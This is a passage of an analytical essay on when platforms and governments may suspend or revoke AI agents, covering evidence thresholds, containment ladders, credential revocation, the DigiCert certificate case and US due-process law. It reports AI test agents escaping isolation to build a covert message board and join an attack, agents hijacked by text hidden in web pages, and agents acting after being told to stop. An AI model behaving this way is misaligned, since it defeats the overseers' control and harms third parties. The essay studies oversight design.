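| 9 | $154,000 | $46,000 | 22.8% |
| 10 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50.0% |

An airline with only the original flag as evidence could justify suspending the agent for the first six days but would have to restore it on the seventh. If the airline had instead decided on the first day to suspend the agent for all ten, the suspension would avert $5.2 million in harm and cost $300,000, for a threshold of 5.5%, which the flag easily meets. The agent would then stay offline from the seventh day to the tenth on evidence too weak to justify any of those days, because the very large benefit of the first few days would outweigh the loss on the last few.

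American criminal procedure has a similar pattern. A police officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them, and the state needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict. Each step takes more from the person and allows more time to collect evidence, and the time matters as much as the severity. An airline can call the cardholder on the first day and read the provider's records on the third. If it still has only the flag on the seventh day, it either hasn't looked for more evidence or has looked and found none, and finding none should lower p.

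The low threshold for the first day is justified only if someone then reviews the case. In *Addington* the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a lower standard of proof than in criminal cases, partly because doctors, family and friends would go on watching the patient and could get mistakes corrected. A suspended agent may have nobody watching. If no one reviews the case, the honest provider loses far more than the $10,000 for one day, so a 1% threshold is too low.

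Elapsed time is only a rough guide to H and C. If an agent has found a hole in the airline's booking system that will take a month to close, keeping the agent cut off on the tenth day may still avert $990,000 in losses. With C at $50,000, the threshold that day would be 4.8% rather than 50%. A provider could also exploit a rising standard by withholding its records until the airline's evidence is no longer strong enough. The airline could reasonably treat unexplained silence as evidence against the provider if it has told the provider what to produce and the provider is able to produce it.

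### Whether wrongful permission corrects itself

The formula treats a dollar lost to a false positive the same as a dollar lost to a false negative. Easterbrook (1984) argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* that courts policing competition should lean towards permission, because wrongly permitting a practice is an error that tends to correct itself, unlike wrongly condemning one. If a court lets a monopoly stand, its high prices eventually attract new competitors. McChesney (2010), in *Easterbrook on Errors*, adds that price-fixing rings tend to break down because each member can gain by betraying the others. But if a court condemns a useful practice, the precedent threatens every other firm that might use it, and the public may lose the benefits permanently.

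Easterbrook also argued that most cooperation between businesses is beneficial, so a court that doesn't understand a practice will usually do little harm by allowing it. He also saw that when harmful arrangements are rare, even a court that is usually right can condemn more harmless arrangements than harmful ones. If 5% of a kind of arrangement is harmful and courts err 10% of the time, they condemn about twice as many harmless arrangements as harmful ones.

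His premise holds for some agents. A travel agent that picks poor hotels will lose its customers to a better one without the airline's help, because the people it harms chose it. But a card thief's victims never chose the agent, so no competitor can win them away, and a successful theft funds the next. Some of the damage is also permanent. Competition between model companies could not make the data exposed in the Hugging Face break-in secret again. The harm may shrink over time as banks reverse charges and engineers close security holes, but only because someone noticed it and intervened.

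The other half of the premise, that wrongful condemnations last, is partly true of agents. A platform can reverse a suspension in a minute, and one suspension doesn't bind anyone else. A blocklist that many companies share is closer to a precedent, because one company's mistake then shuts the agent out of all of them. A suspension also stops new evidence from coming in. If the airline leaves ten doubtful agents running, complaints and card refunds will gradually show which are harmful, but if it suspends all ten, the honest ones can do nothing more to show that they are honest. Easterbrook saw something similar in court, where once judges had condemned a practice, firms stopped defending it and the judges lost the chance to discover their mistake.

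Even antitrust scholars dispute the premise. In *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, Baker (2015) argues that antitrust conservatives are wrong to believe that markets correct themselves and that bad precedents outlast market power. Easterbrook accepted a flat prohibition on conduct that is nearly always harmful, such as price-fixing between competitors who don't otherwise cooperate. A sensible standard for agents would also treat conduct that is nearly always harmful differently. A platform has good reason to wait when an agent merely does something odd or serves its own customers badly, but waiting won't correct the problem when the agent appears to be taking credentials from strangers.

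One of Easterbrook's filters is useful whether or not the premise holds. He would look at who is complaining, because a business that sues a rival over a practice is often being hurt by honest competition. Likewise, a fraud report from a rival travel company should raise p less than the same report from a cardholder.

### Deterrence and chilling

The discussion so far has left out how a standard of proof changes behavior. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that this is much of what a standard does, because people adjust their conduct to the standard they expect. A lower threshold deters some harmful acts but also discourages some useful ones, because honest people fear being mistaken for offenders. On this view, the right threshold depends on how many acts of each kind a small change in it would prevent, and on how much those acts matter. Weak evidence should suffice when the harmful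 acts are severe and easy to deter and there is little useful activity to discourage. If a low standard would discourage much useful activity, and the harmful acts are minor and would happen anyway, the evidence should be very strong.

How far this departs from C / (C + H) depends on the kind of decision. Kaplow treats licensing a driver or approving a drug as regulating future conduct, where the immediate results matter most. For these decisions, the right threshold depends on how common harmful cases are, how clearly the evidence separates them from harmless ones, and how much a prohibition gains or loses in each case. The first two factors determine p and the last supplies H and C, so the result is essentially the formula above. Revoking a drunk driver's licence is a mixed case because it takes that driver off the road and also warns others, so Kaplow would add the two sets of effects.

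Emergency suspensions can also discourage both careless and useful conduct. Suppose a platform lowers its threshold for suspension from 50% to 10%, and the extra suspensions directly save $3 million a year more than they cost. Twenty careless providers begin to test their agents properly, which prevents another $50,000 of harm each, or $1 million in all. But 400 honest providers stop offering group bookings because those set off fraud alarms, and each loses business worth $12,000 to itself and its customers, or $4.8 million in all. Counting these indirect effects, the lower threshold produces a net loss of $800,000 a year.

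These figures are invented, and Kaplow concedes that real ones are hard to get. Even without them, we can say who would respond to the threat of a suspension. A provider that skipped its tests might. A thief with a supply of stolen accounts would lose little and move to the next one. An outsider who hides instructions in a hotel's web page loses nothing when the airline suspends the agent that read them, though the threat may push the agent's provider to defend it better. A one-day suspension is a small penalty, so it neither deters nor chills much, and the simple formula is a fair approximation. Both effects grow as suspensions get longer and closer to termination.

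Kaplow also shows that demanding stronger proof can lead to more wrongful findings. If a platform demands so much proof that fraudsters prefer it, it will have more fraud to investigate, and more honest providers will come under suspicion. Suppose the number of honest providers under investigation rises from 1,000 to 3,000, while the share wrongly suspended falls from 2% to 1%. Wrongful suspensions then rise from 20 to 30. Kaplow considers this result plausible but doesn't claim it is common.

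### Harms without a price

H and C have to be in the same units, but some harms have no obvious price. If an agent may be leaking the medical notes of 300 hotel guests, for example, an airline can't look up the cost of that harm. *American Hospital Supply* drew a similar complaint. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls Posner's efforts to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice" and argues that econometrics should be kept out of preliminary injunction motions. Posner had tried to prevent this objection by writing that he meant only to set out the factors and how they relate, not to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket".

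The formula doesn't require prices, however, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of H to C. Suppose the airline can say only that the leak would be between 5 and 20 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. The threshold is then between about 5% and 17%. If the airline estimates the probability at 40% from the evidence, it can act without narrowing the ratio, and if it estimates 1%, it should leave the agent alone. It needs a more precise ratio only when the probability falls between 5% and 17%.

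Any threshold for suspension implies a comparison of the harms, even if the platform never states one. A platform that always suspends at 50% acts as if the two errors were equally bad, and one that waits for 90% acts as if a wrongful suspension were nine times as bad as the other error. But people can reasonably disagree about whether a privacy breach is 5 or 200 times as bad as a week's lost sales, and calculation can't resolve that disagreement. A platform can also justify almost any decision if it picks its figures afterward. Publishing rough ratios for common types of harm in advance would make this harder.

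### Catastrophic harm

If H is large enough, the threshold falls almost to zero. Suppose an agent could help to cause a disaster costing $10 billion, and a wrongful suspension still costs $100,000. The threshold is then one in 100,000. On the hypothetical platform where one agent in 1,000 is harmful, someone applying the formula carelessly would suspend all million agents without examining any of them, because the average agent's chance of being harmful already exceeds the threshold.

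Part of the mistake is to confuse the probability that an agent is harmful in some way with the probability that it will cause a disaster. One agent in 1,000 may be harmful, but most of those commit card fraud or something smaller, and H must measure the same harm whose probability is p. The chance that a particular travel agent is about to shut down a power grid may be one in a billion, which is far below the threshold even for a $10 billion loss. A suspension also has to prevent the disaster, and closing one account may achieve almost nothing if the attacker can continue with a downloaded model on its own computer.

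C also grows when a platform suspends thousands of agents at once. A traveller whose agent goes offline can normally use another, but not if the platform has suspended all of them. If C were estimated at $100,000 for suspending a single agent, that figure would be much too low for each agent in a mass suspension.

Very small probabilities remain a problem, because nobody can reliably tell a one-in-50,000 risk from a one-in-500,000 risk by looking at a strange log entry. Yet with these figures, the first would justify a suspension and the second would not. A sensible rule would therefore require some specific evidence about the agent, however large H is. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court had a similar worry that a jury might commit someone based on "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct". This minimum requirement departs from the formula and will occasionally allow a terrible harm.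 The main reason to accept it is that otherwise people could justify any suspension by imagining a large enough disaster.

Once there is specific evidence, a low threshold for cutting off an agent is right, even though it will produce many false positives. If a platform finds from its logs that an agent is gathering passwords for a hospital's control systems, and experts put the chance of a planned attack at 2%, the platform should cut the agent off at once. No attack would be planned in 49 out of 50 such cases, which is a good reason to review the decision the same day.

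### Costs that fall on others

The formula gives the right threshold only if H and C include everybody's losses, but a self-interested platform will count only its own. In the seat-fee case, the platform might bear $15,000 of the $20,000 harm, because it has to refund angry customers, but only $2,000 of the $100,000 cost of a wrongful suspension, in lost commission. Its private threshold would then be 2,000 / 17,000, or 12%, instead of the correct 83%.

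The bias can also lead a platform to demand too much evidence. In the stolen-card case, suppose the banks and cardholders bear nearly all of the $900,000 loss and the platform only $10,000, while suspending an honest agent would cost the platform $30,000 in commission. Its private threshold is then 75%, although the right one is 10%.

An obvious remedy is to make the platform compensate those it wrongly suspends, so that it bears the full $100,000 in both cases. The table shows the effect.

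| Case | All losses counted | Platform's own losses only | Platform also compensates for wrongful suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted seat fees | 83% | 12% | 87% |
| Stolen cards | 10% | 75% | 91% |

Making platforms pay for wrongful cutoffs nearly solves the first problem but makes the second worse. A platform that pays for wrongful cutoffs but not for the harm it fails to stop will be too slow to cut off an agent that steals from third parties. It would set the right evidence threshold in both cases only if it were also liable for harm it could have prevented.

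Neither payment fully solves the problem when the platform competes with the agent. If the platform expects a rival's suspension to lose it $2,000 in commission and bring in $5,000 in new bookings, its private C is minus $3,000, and it gains from the suspension even if it is certain that the agent is harmless. Kaplow discusses the related danger that a government may prosecute its political opponents, and sees a case there for a very demanding standard. But such prosecutions are hard to tell from honest ones, and a demanding standard for everybody lets more offenders go free. Commercial rivalry is usually easier to spot, since a platform that sells its own shopping agent advertises it. Such a platform could keep the low first-day threshold for thefts in progress, and somebody without a competing product could judge the evidence before each extension.

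## How much to cut off

A suspending party can reduce the harm from a mistake by cutting off less. Suppose a booking agent has 40,000 users, and an airline's alarm flags 12 sessions (single runs of the agent for one user) that seem to be buying tickets with stolen cards. The alarm is right about all 12, but the airline doesn't know that yet. If nobody acts, each session will buy six more $500 tickets that day, for a total theft of $36,000. Stopping the 12 sessions would cost their users about $5 each in lost service if they were honest, or $60 in total. The threshold formula therefore justifies stopping them if the probability of fraud is above about 0.2%, so even a detector whose flags are right 8.7% of the time would be accurate enough.

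Suspending the provider would cost each of its 40,000 users that $5, or $200,000 in total. It would also stop the $36,000 theft, but the narrower cut would do that too, so only the additional harm it prevents can justify the wider cut. If the airline suspects a hole in the provider's program that would let thieves take another $1 million that day, it should be about 17% sure the hole exists before it suspends the provider.

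A narrower cut can require as much evidence as a broader one if it prevents very little harm. For example, blocking one purchase achieves almost nothing when the thief can try again a second later with another card. A narrower cut requires less evidence only if narrowing it reduces the harm from a mistaken cut faster than it reduces the harm prevented.

### From one purchase to a whole model

*AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, recommends proportionate intervention and proposes a "graduated containment ladder" instead of a choice between allowing an agent to run and shutting it down. The table shows such a ladder for the booking agent, assuming the 12 sessions belong to nine users.

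| Step | Evidence that fits | Harm still possible | Who else is hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one purchase | One flag | The thief tries another card or another airline | One traveller, if the purchase was honest |
| Remove the payment tool | Suspicious payments in many sessions, with no other fault | Misuse of existing bookings and personal data | All users, who can still search and check in |
| Slow the agent | Unusual volume with no known cause | Theft at a lower rate | Anyone with an urgent or large booking |
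| Stop one session | A log of the purchase and a cardholder's denial | The same person starts another session | A traveller halfway through a booking |
| Revoke one credential | Signs that somebody has copied it | Use of other credentials derived from it | Any other task that relies on it |
| Suspend one user | Fraud in several of that user's sessions | A new account | The real user, if a thief took over the account |
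| Suspend the provider | A fault common to its users, or a provider that takes part or refuses to act | Thieves move to another agent | The other 39,991 users |
| Withdraw the model version | The same fault in several providers' agents | Copies that people have already downloaded | Every provider and user that relies on that version |

The order is rough, because a mild measure applied to everyone can cost more than a severe one applied to a few. If losing the payment tool costs each user $2, removing it for everyone costs $80,000, while stopping the 12 sessions costs $60. A suspension can also affect more than the agent, as it did for the Google users who reported losing their whole accounts.

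*RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, bases its response on the strength of the evidence. It blocks an action that breaks an explicit rule. If the agent has only exceeded a limit on its usual behaviour, the system holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider. After each hold, it raises the limit by half to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly. This is reasonable for an honest agent that is busy, but it would also let a thief raise a limit of ten purchases an hour to 76 after five holds. The airline would do better to hold a purchase until the cardholder answers.

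Slowing an agent works best when fraud, unlike honest use, requires high volume. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, treats rate limits as containment because they slow harmful behaviour. If the airline allowed each session one purchase a day, the theft would fall from $36,000 to $6,000, and few travellers apart from group organisers would notice.

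Twelve bad sessions are weak evidence against the provider, because any popular booking service might have three for every 10,000 users. To make a stronger case, the airline would have to compare the provider's rate with those of other providers or find a common cause, such as a missing card check that all the thieves exploited. The provider's response is also evidence. If the provider closes the 12 sessions within ten minutes of a warning, the airline probably doesn't need to suspend it.

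The thefts are even weaker evidence against the model, because an agent built on another model would probably have bought the same tickets. But if text hidden in a hotel page had hijacked the sessions, and the same text also hijacked other providers' agents running the same model version, the model company would have good reason to withdraw that version.

### Coming back under a new name

The main argument for a broad cut is that narrow ones leave the wrongdoer free to return. Thieves who lose 12 sessions can open 12 more, and a dishonest provider can register again under another name. South describes services that let any program register and get credentials without a link to a real developer or organisation. Suspending one of these registrations does not show who controls it.

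Shutting agents down can fail even inside one company. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used their credentials for a shared software repository to turn it into a message board. The experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

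However, a broader cut under the old name does little to stop someone who returns under a new one. If the airline suspends all 40,000 users, the thieves can sign up with another agent, while honest travellers lose access. In OpenAI's case, the wipe removed the board but evidently left new agents able to build another, so removing that ability might have been more effective than deleting everything the agents had written.

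Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering every agent to an identified legal person and having banks, airlines and other businesses refuse unregistered ones. These businesses would then refuse an agent that returned under a new name unless someone was answerable for it. They concede that this cannot stop anyone from copying a downloadable model onto hardware outside the system. It only limits what the copy can obtain from businesses that check registration.

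A broad cut is right when evidence, such as a shared bank account or the same unusual code, ties the new accounts to the old provider. The platform should then cut off the provider under every name it uses, and give the provider's honest users a way to retrieve their bookings.

### Revocation through a chain of agents

The booking agent may ask another company's hotel agent to find a room, and the hotel agent may ask a payment agent to pay the deposit. Each agent gives the next one a credential derived from its own, ideally with narrower permissions. The hotel agent might be allowed to spend €200, and the payment agent to make a single payment of €50. If the traveller cancels the booking agent's credential, the two credentials derived from it should stop working too.

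How well revocation works depends on how services check credentials. A service that checks each credential with its original issuer detects a revocation immediately, but the checks slow the service down. Some tokens let the holder make a copy with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer, and the issuer then has no clear way to cancel copies further down the chain. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved".

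One remedy is to limit how many times a credential can be used. An agent making one purchase a second could make 600 purchases with a token that expires after ten minutes, but only three with a token limited to three uses. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another remedy, the heartbeat credential, which stops working unless the agent above keeps proving that it is still live. This limits how long a cut-off sub-agent can keep operating.

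Revoking everything below the booking agent can also go too far. Suppose a company's expenses agent uses the same payment agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, call it over-revocation if the payment agent loses the authority that the expenses agent gave it. Under-revocation is the opposite error, for example when a sub-agent in another organisation keeps working because the first organisation's system cannot see it. Their rule is

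T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

G is the network of delegations, e is the delegation being withdrawn, and reach is the set of agents with an unbroken chain of authority from a trusted source. The backslash means "except", so the rule revokes the agents that had authority before the withdrawal, except those that still have it afterwards. The payment agent therefore keeps working for the expenses agent. If the booking and expenses agents both withdraw, the system must calculate the two withdrawals together, because each taken separately would seem to leave the payment agent with another source of authority.

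Liu and colleagues replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. Their rule preserved all 320 shared agents that a simple cascade would have cut off even though they had another valid source of authority. The rule works when a permission is withdrawn, but not when an agent is compromised. If thieves control the payment agent, it should lose all its authority, whoever granted it.

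Revoking an agent's credentials also differs from removing its identity. South warns that an agent with revoked credentials may keep its registration and trusted relationships, which an attacker could use later. Removal deletes the identity and requires every connected system to delete the agent's permissions. Removal is therefore a poor emergency measure, because a provider that wins its appeal would have to rebuild those connections. The airline can revoke the credentials while it investigates, then remove the identity if it decides on termination.

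Neither step necessarily settles the legal position. Blycha and colleagues distinguish removing an agent's technical access from ending its legal authority. At common law, somebody who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a third party who deals with it in good faith without having heard of the revocation. A hotel that accepts a booking five minutes after the revocation may therefore still expect payment. Their proposed system would send the revocation to the hotel's software, and a hotel that missed the message could rely on the agent's credential only until the credential expired. Where stopping the agent completely would cause large losses, they would narrow its permissions instead.

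### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent may keep acting after its operator tells it to stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for running agents and found that none reliably prevented actions while a run was paused, cancelled or out of time. Five of the six can ask for approval before an action, and in all five, a second action from the same step went ahead while the first waited for approval. This should be uncommon in everyday use, since models doing realistic customer-service tasks made their changes one at a time. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user interrupted a 30-second command three times. The program reported it as aborted each time, but the command kept running and took effect.

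Revoking the token may not help either. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that an agent may already have queued a job or made a reservation with another company, which can complete it without checking the token again. To stop the 12 sessions, the airline should block their purchases at its own checkout rather than rely on the provider's stop button. Khan built a similar outside gate. In tests, it blocked every violation, provided that no action could bypass it, and added about a millisecond to each action.

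Successfully stopping an agent can leave a task half finished. If the airline suspends the provider, some honest travellers will have paid without receiving a ticket. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that repairs such as refunds need their own permissions and can fail. A platform that revokes every credential may therefore block the refund. Some actions, such as sending a message, cannot really be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions by how reversible they are and requiring explicit permission for the irreversible ones. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed, only 27 offered any way to roll back.

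Other services may already have used the agent's output. Zhan and colleagues put a corrupted schedule into a smart-home system and raised the alarm 15 seconds after an assistant began using it. Blocking only the schedule still let 13 wrong lamp commands through. Blocking all device commands stopped those, but also stopped all ten commands from an unrelated automation agent. Tracing which agents had read the schedule and revoking only the assistant's control of the lamp stopped the 13 wrong commands and let the ten unrelated ones through. The assistant still gave about 33 wrong answers, because the researchers had chosen to protect the devices and not the conversation, but pausing the assistant stopped those as well.

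When a suspension was lifted in two of Khan's frameworks, which share a design, the resumed run repeated an action from before the pause, so a traveller could pay for the same flight twice after a false alarm. A hasty shutdown can also destroy the records that would clear the provider. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, recommends pausing an agent's ability to act and revoking its short-lived credentials while preserving the session for investigators.

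The airline's safest course is usually to block new purchases, have the provider save the records, let refunds finish under a restricted credential, and then revoke the remaining access, in that order. It should also block refunds if the thieves are using them to collect the money.

### DigiCert and Alegeus

In July 2024, thousands of organisations that had done nothing wrong risked being cut off because of a security deadline. The mistake was made by DigiCert, which issues the certificates that prove to a browser that a website is genuine. Some customers had put a random code in a web domain's records to show that they controlled it, but DigiCert's software had left out the underscore that should have come before the code.

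DigiCert publicly called the resulting risk practically negligible. A commenter on Jeremy Rowley's first report for the company, in *DigiCert*, disagreed because some services let strangers create their own subdomains but reserve names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a stranger might have obtained a certificate for somebody else's domain.

Industry rules required DigiCert to revoke such certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert could not tell from its records which codes had lacked the underscore, so it decided to revoke all 83,267 certificates that might be affected, which belonged to 6,807 customers. It warned customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July, according to Jeremy Rowley (2024) in *DigiCert*, a second report on Mozilla's public bug tracker.

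One customer, Alegeus, ran a payment platform for health benefits. According to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), Alegeus told a federal court in Utah that hundreds of its clients had to help replace the certificates, and that its contracts generally entitled those clients to much more than 24 hours' notice. On 30 July the court barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first. It ruled without hearing DigiCert, about an hour after Alegeus applied and less than four hours before the deadline.

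Within an hour of the order, DigiCert decided to allow delays until 3 August at the latest, but only for customers who asked. In a status notice, DigiCert (2024) told customers to email an explanation of their exceptional circumstances by 31 July, or it would revoke their certificates. So many customers did so that staff could not review every claim, and on 1 August DigiCert gave the extension to every customer that had not finished. It had revoked all 83,267 certificates by the evening of 3 August. The court lifted its order the same day, at both companies' request.

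CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to certificate companies and browser makers, quotes a warning that customers could use such orders "en masse" to get around security controls. Alegeus had argued that a delay would not harm DigiCert. The presentation answers that the industry must explain to courts how secure certificates benefit the public.

A reader of *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* reasonably argued that delaying the revocation of Alegeus's certificates seemed to pose little risk compared with knocking out healthcare systems, because the company's lawsuit showed that it had authorised them. The missing underscore was a reason to suspect every certificate issued without it, but the lawsuit was better evidence about Alegeus's.

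DigiCert could not use such evidence widely because it had planned to refuse all delays and had not recorded which customers had a serious case. A member of Google's Chrome team suggested checking each domain in several independent ways from the start, so that a flaw in one check need not force a revocation. Another commenter thought DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards. That would have left Alegeus no time to go to court, but patients could have lost access to their health accounts without warning.

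## When a government may suspend first and hear later

The judge in Utah who protected Alegeus ruled before hearing from DigiCert. Government agencies sometimes also close a business or take away a licence before the owner can answer. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on the states. Due process normally requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government acts. A government that suspended an agent provider in the first hour of an incident would have to show why its case was an exception.

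### Mathews v. Eldridge

George Eldridge had received disability benefits for about four years when a state agency reviewed his case in 1972. It read his answers to a questionnaire and his doctors' reports, decided that he could work again, and invited him to reply in writing. He did, but the Social Security Administration stopped his payments. He was entitled to a full hearing afterwards, but a decision typically took more than a year.

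In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his disability payments stopped. It weighed three factors that American courts still use: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the probable value of any extra safeguard; and the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of that safeguard. The Court thought such cases could usually be decided from written medical reports, and Eldridge would have received the missed payments in full if he had won. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had meanwhile lost its house and furniture and was sleeping in one bed.

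The factors roughly match the quantities in the break-even formula. The private interest is most of C, and the government's interest is H plus the cost of a hearing. The middle factor concerns how much a hearing would probably change p.

A court weighs these factors only if the government has taken something that due process protects, and a damaged reputation is not enough by itself. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) considered the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies" for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, had a protected interest because the listing damaged its reputation and disqualified it from some government contracts. It did not have to identify a contract it had lost. Ordering an agent provider to stop doing business would easily count as taking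 a protected interest. An agency's decision to remove the agent from its own computers probably would not, unless it also barred the provider from bidding on future contracts.

### Applying the factors to an agent provider

Suppose a statute lets a federal agency suspend the travel-booking provider, and banks report that its agent is charging stolen cards. The provider's interest is strong, because the order stops all its sales and the government usually pays no damages for an honest regulatory mistake. In that respect the provider is worse off than Eldridge, who could have recovered his withheld benefits.

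How useful an extra safeguard is depends on who holds the missing evidence. If the question is whether customers told the agent to make the purchases, the provider's records may settle it, so asking for them is very useful. But if 300 cardholders have already denied the charges, the provider may have little to add. The agency could provide this safeguard without a trial, by emailing the provider a list of the suspicious purchases and allowing four hours for a reply.

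Sending the email would cost the government almost nothing, but the thefts would continue during those four hours, and a dishonest provider might use the warning to destroy records.

The speed of the later review matters as much as any of this, because an agency that can review its orders quickly can justify acting on much weaker evidence. Suppose a guilty provider's agent steals $900,000 a day, an innocent provider would lose $100,000 a day under suspension, and a four-hour exchange of emails would reliably show which it is. Hearing a guilty provider first costs $150,000 in thefts. Suspending an innocent one first costs $100,000 a day until somebody reviews the order. If the review also takes four hours, suspending first is better whenever the chance of guilt is above 10%. The chance has to be above 40% if the review comes after one day, and above 90% if it comes after two weeks.

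### Six cases of acting first

In October 1906, Chicago officials decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold store had gone bad, and ordered the storage company to hand them over to be destroyed. When the company refused, the city stopped all goods from entering or leaving the store. The Supreme Court held in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908) that a city could seize and destroy rotten food without a hearing first, because people might otherwise eat it. The company objected that frozen poultry could safely wait, but the Court left that judgement to the city. Instead of getting a hearing first, the company could sue afterwards, and the officials would have to pay if the food had been sound. Officials are now less likely to have to pay, since immunity protects them from many such suits.

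*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) extended the idea from rotten food to misleading labels. Federal officials had seized shipments of Nutrilite, a food supplement, in several places at once. They claimed only that a booklet sold with it misled buyers about what it could cure, not that it was dangerous. The Court allowed the seizures because an official had first found probable cause and a court would hear the whole case before condemning the goods. It compared the official's finding to a prosecutor's decision to bring charges. Justice Jackson, dissenting, took seriously the company's complaint that the government had brought many actions at once to destroy its business before it could defend itself.

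The Court decided two licence cases on the same day in 1979. In *Mackey v. Montrym*, police in Massachusetts had arrested Donald Montrym for drunk driving after a collision and reported that he refused a breath test. State law required a 90-day licence suspension for refusing. The justices upheld the suspension by five votes to four. Instead of holding a prior hearing, the state relied on the arresting officer's sworn report, which another witness to the refusal and the police chief had to endorse. A driver could also get a hearing to contest the report on the day he handed in his licence.

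In *Barry v. Barchi*, New York suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after a post-race test found a stimulant in one of his horses. Barchi denied any knowledge of the drug and passed two lie-detector tests. The Court held that the chemical test, along with a rule presuming the trainer responsible, was enough to suspend him before a hearing. But the law set no date for a later hearing and gave the racing board 30 days after the hearing to decide. Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it, so the Court found the procedure unconstitutional.

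Nine years later, the Court decided *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). The FDIC had suspended James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to federal bank regulators. By statute, he could have a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court unanimously upheld the suspension. The grand jury, which was independent of the FDIC, had already found probable cause, and the justices accepted a wait of up to 90 days to allow a careful decision.

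*Gilbert v. Homar* (1997) concerned Richard Homar, a policeman at a state university in Pennsylvania. State police arrested him in a drug raid and charged him with a felony, and the university suspended him without pay. Again the Court found no right to a prior hearing, because someone other than his employer had arrested and charged him. But prosecutors dropped the charges six days after the arrest, and the university did not hear his side for another two and a half weeks. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether that was too slow, noting that the risk of a mistake had risen after the charges were dropped.

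### What the government needs in place of a hearing

*Mallen* is the Court's best summary of these cases. An important public interest can justify acting before a hearing in limited cases that demand speed, if there is "substantial assurance" that the action is not baseless. *Barchi* also requires a prompt hearing afterward.

The government must show a specific need for speed. In the Hesai case, the Pentagon argued that companies, if warned, might move assets around to hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia rejected this because the Pentagon had not shown how a warning would lead Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been on the list, to do so. He contrasted an older case in which the government seized a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. An agency could make a similar argument about a thief who holds 5,000 working card numbers and would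 use them all within an hour of a warning. The argument would be harder to make about an honest provider whose agent has been hijacked by text on a hotel page, because warning that provider would do no harm and might stop the thefts sooner.

The assurance took a different form in each case: an inspection, an official's finding, a sworn report, a chemical test, an indictment, an arrest. Only the last two came from a body clearly separate from the one that imposed the suspension, so complete independence can't be a fixed requirement. But the evidence behind most of these suspensions was much better than an automated flag that is right 8.7% of the time. A bank's report of confirmed fraud, or an outside investigator's finding that the provider's code has a security vulnerability, would be closer to the evidence in those cases. An agency that both runs the detector and orders the suspension has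 no outside confirmation that the flag is correct.

How soon the later hearing must be held depends on how much the delay would harm the person waiting. The 90 days allowed in *Mallen* would be far too long for a start-up that will run out of money in three weeks. *Homar* also suggests that new evidence can require a review before the scheduled hearing. If the banks withdraw their fraud reports on the second day, the agency should not wait for a hearing set for the tenth.

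### Notice for holders of a federal licence

Congress has added a rule for licences in section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act. Before a federal agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and a cure period, in which the holder can show that it complies with the law or start complying.

The rule has two exceptions. The agency can skip the notice and the cure period if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A provider that knowingly helped card thieves would fall under the first exception, and one whose agent was still draining accounts would probably fall under the second. The word "interest" is broad enough to cover many other cases. But neither exception removes the separate constitutional right to be heard, and agencies that regulate aviation, drugs and securities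 have their own deadlines for reviewing emergency actions.

Most agent providers hold no federal licence, so the rule seldom helps them today. That could change if Congress set up a register of agents like the one Blycha and colleagues propose. The Act defines a licence to include a registration or any other form of permission, so removing an agent from the register would probably count as revoking a licence.

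### Why these rules do not bind private companies

The Constitution limits governments, but nearly all the suspending parties described so far are private. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a non-profit company that ran New York's public-access television channels had suspended two producers after showing their film, which criticised the company. They sued under the First Amendment and lost in the Supreme Court by five votes to four, even though the city had chosen the company to run the channels. A private body counts as the government only in limited circumstances, such as when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, when the government compels its action, or when the two act jointly. Running a television channel did not qualify. The dissenters thought the company had taken over the city's role and should be treated as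 the government.

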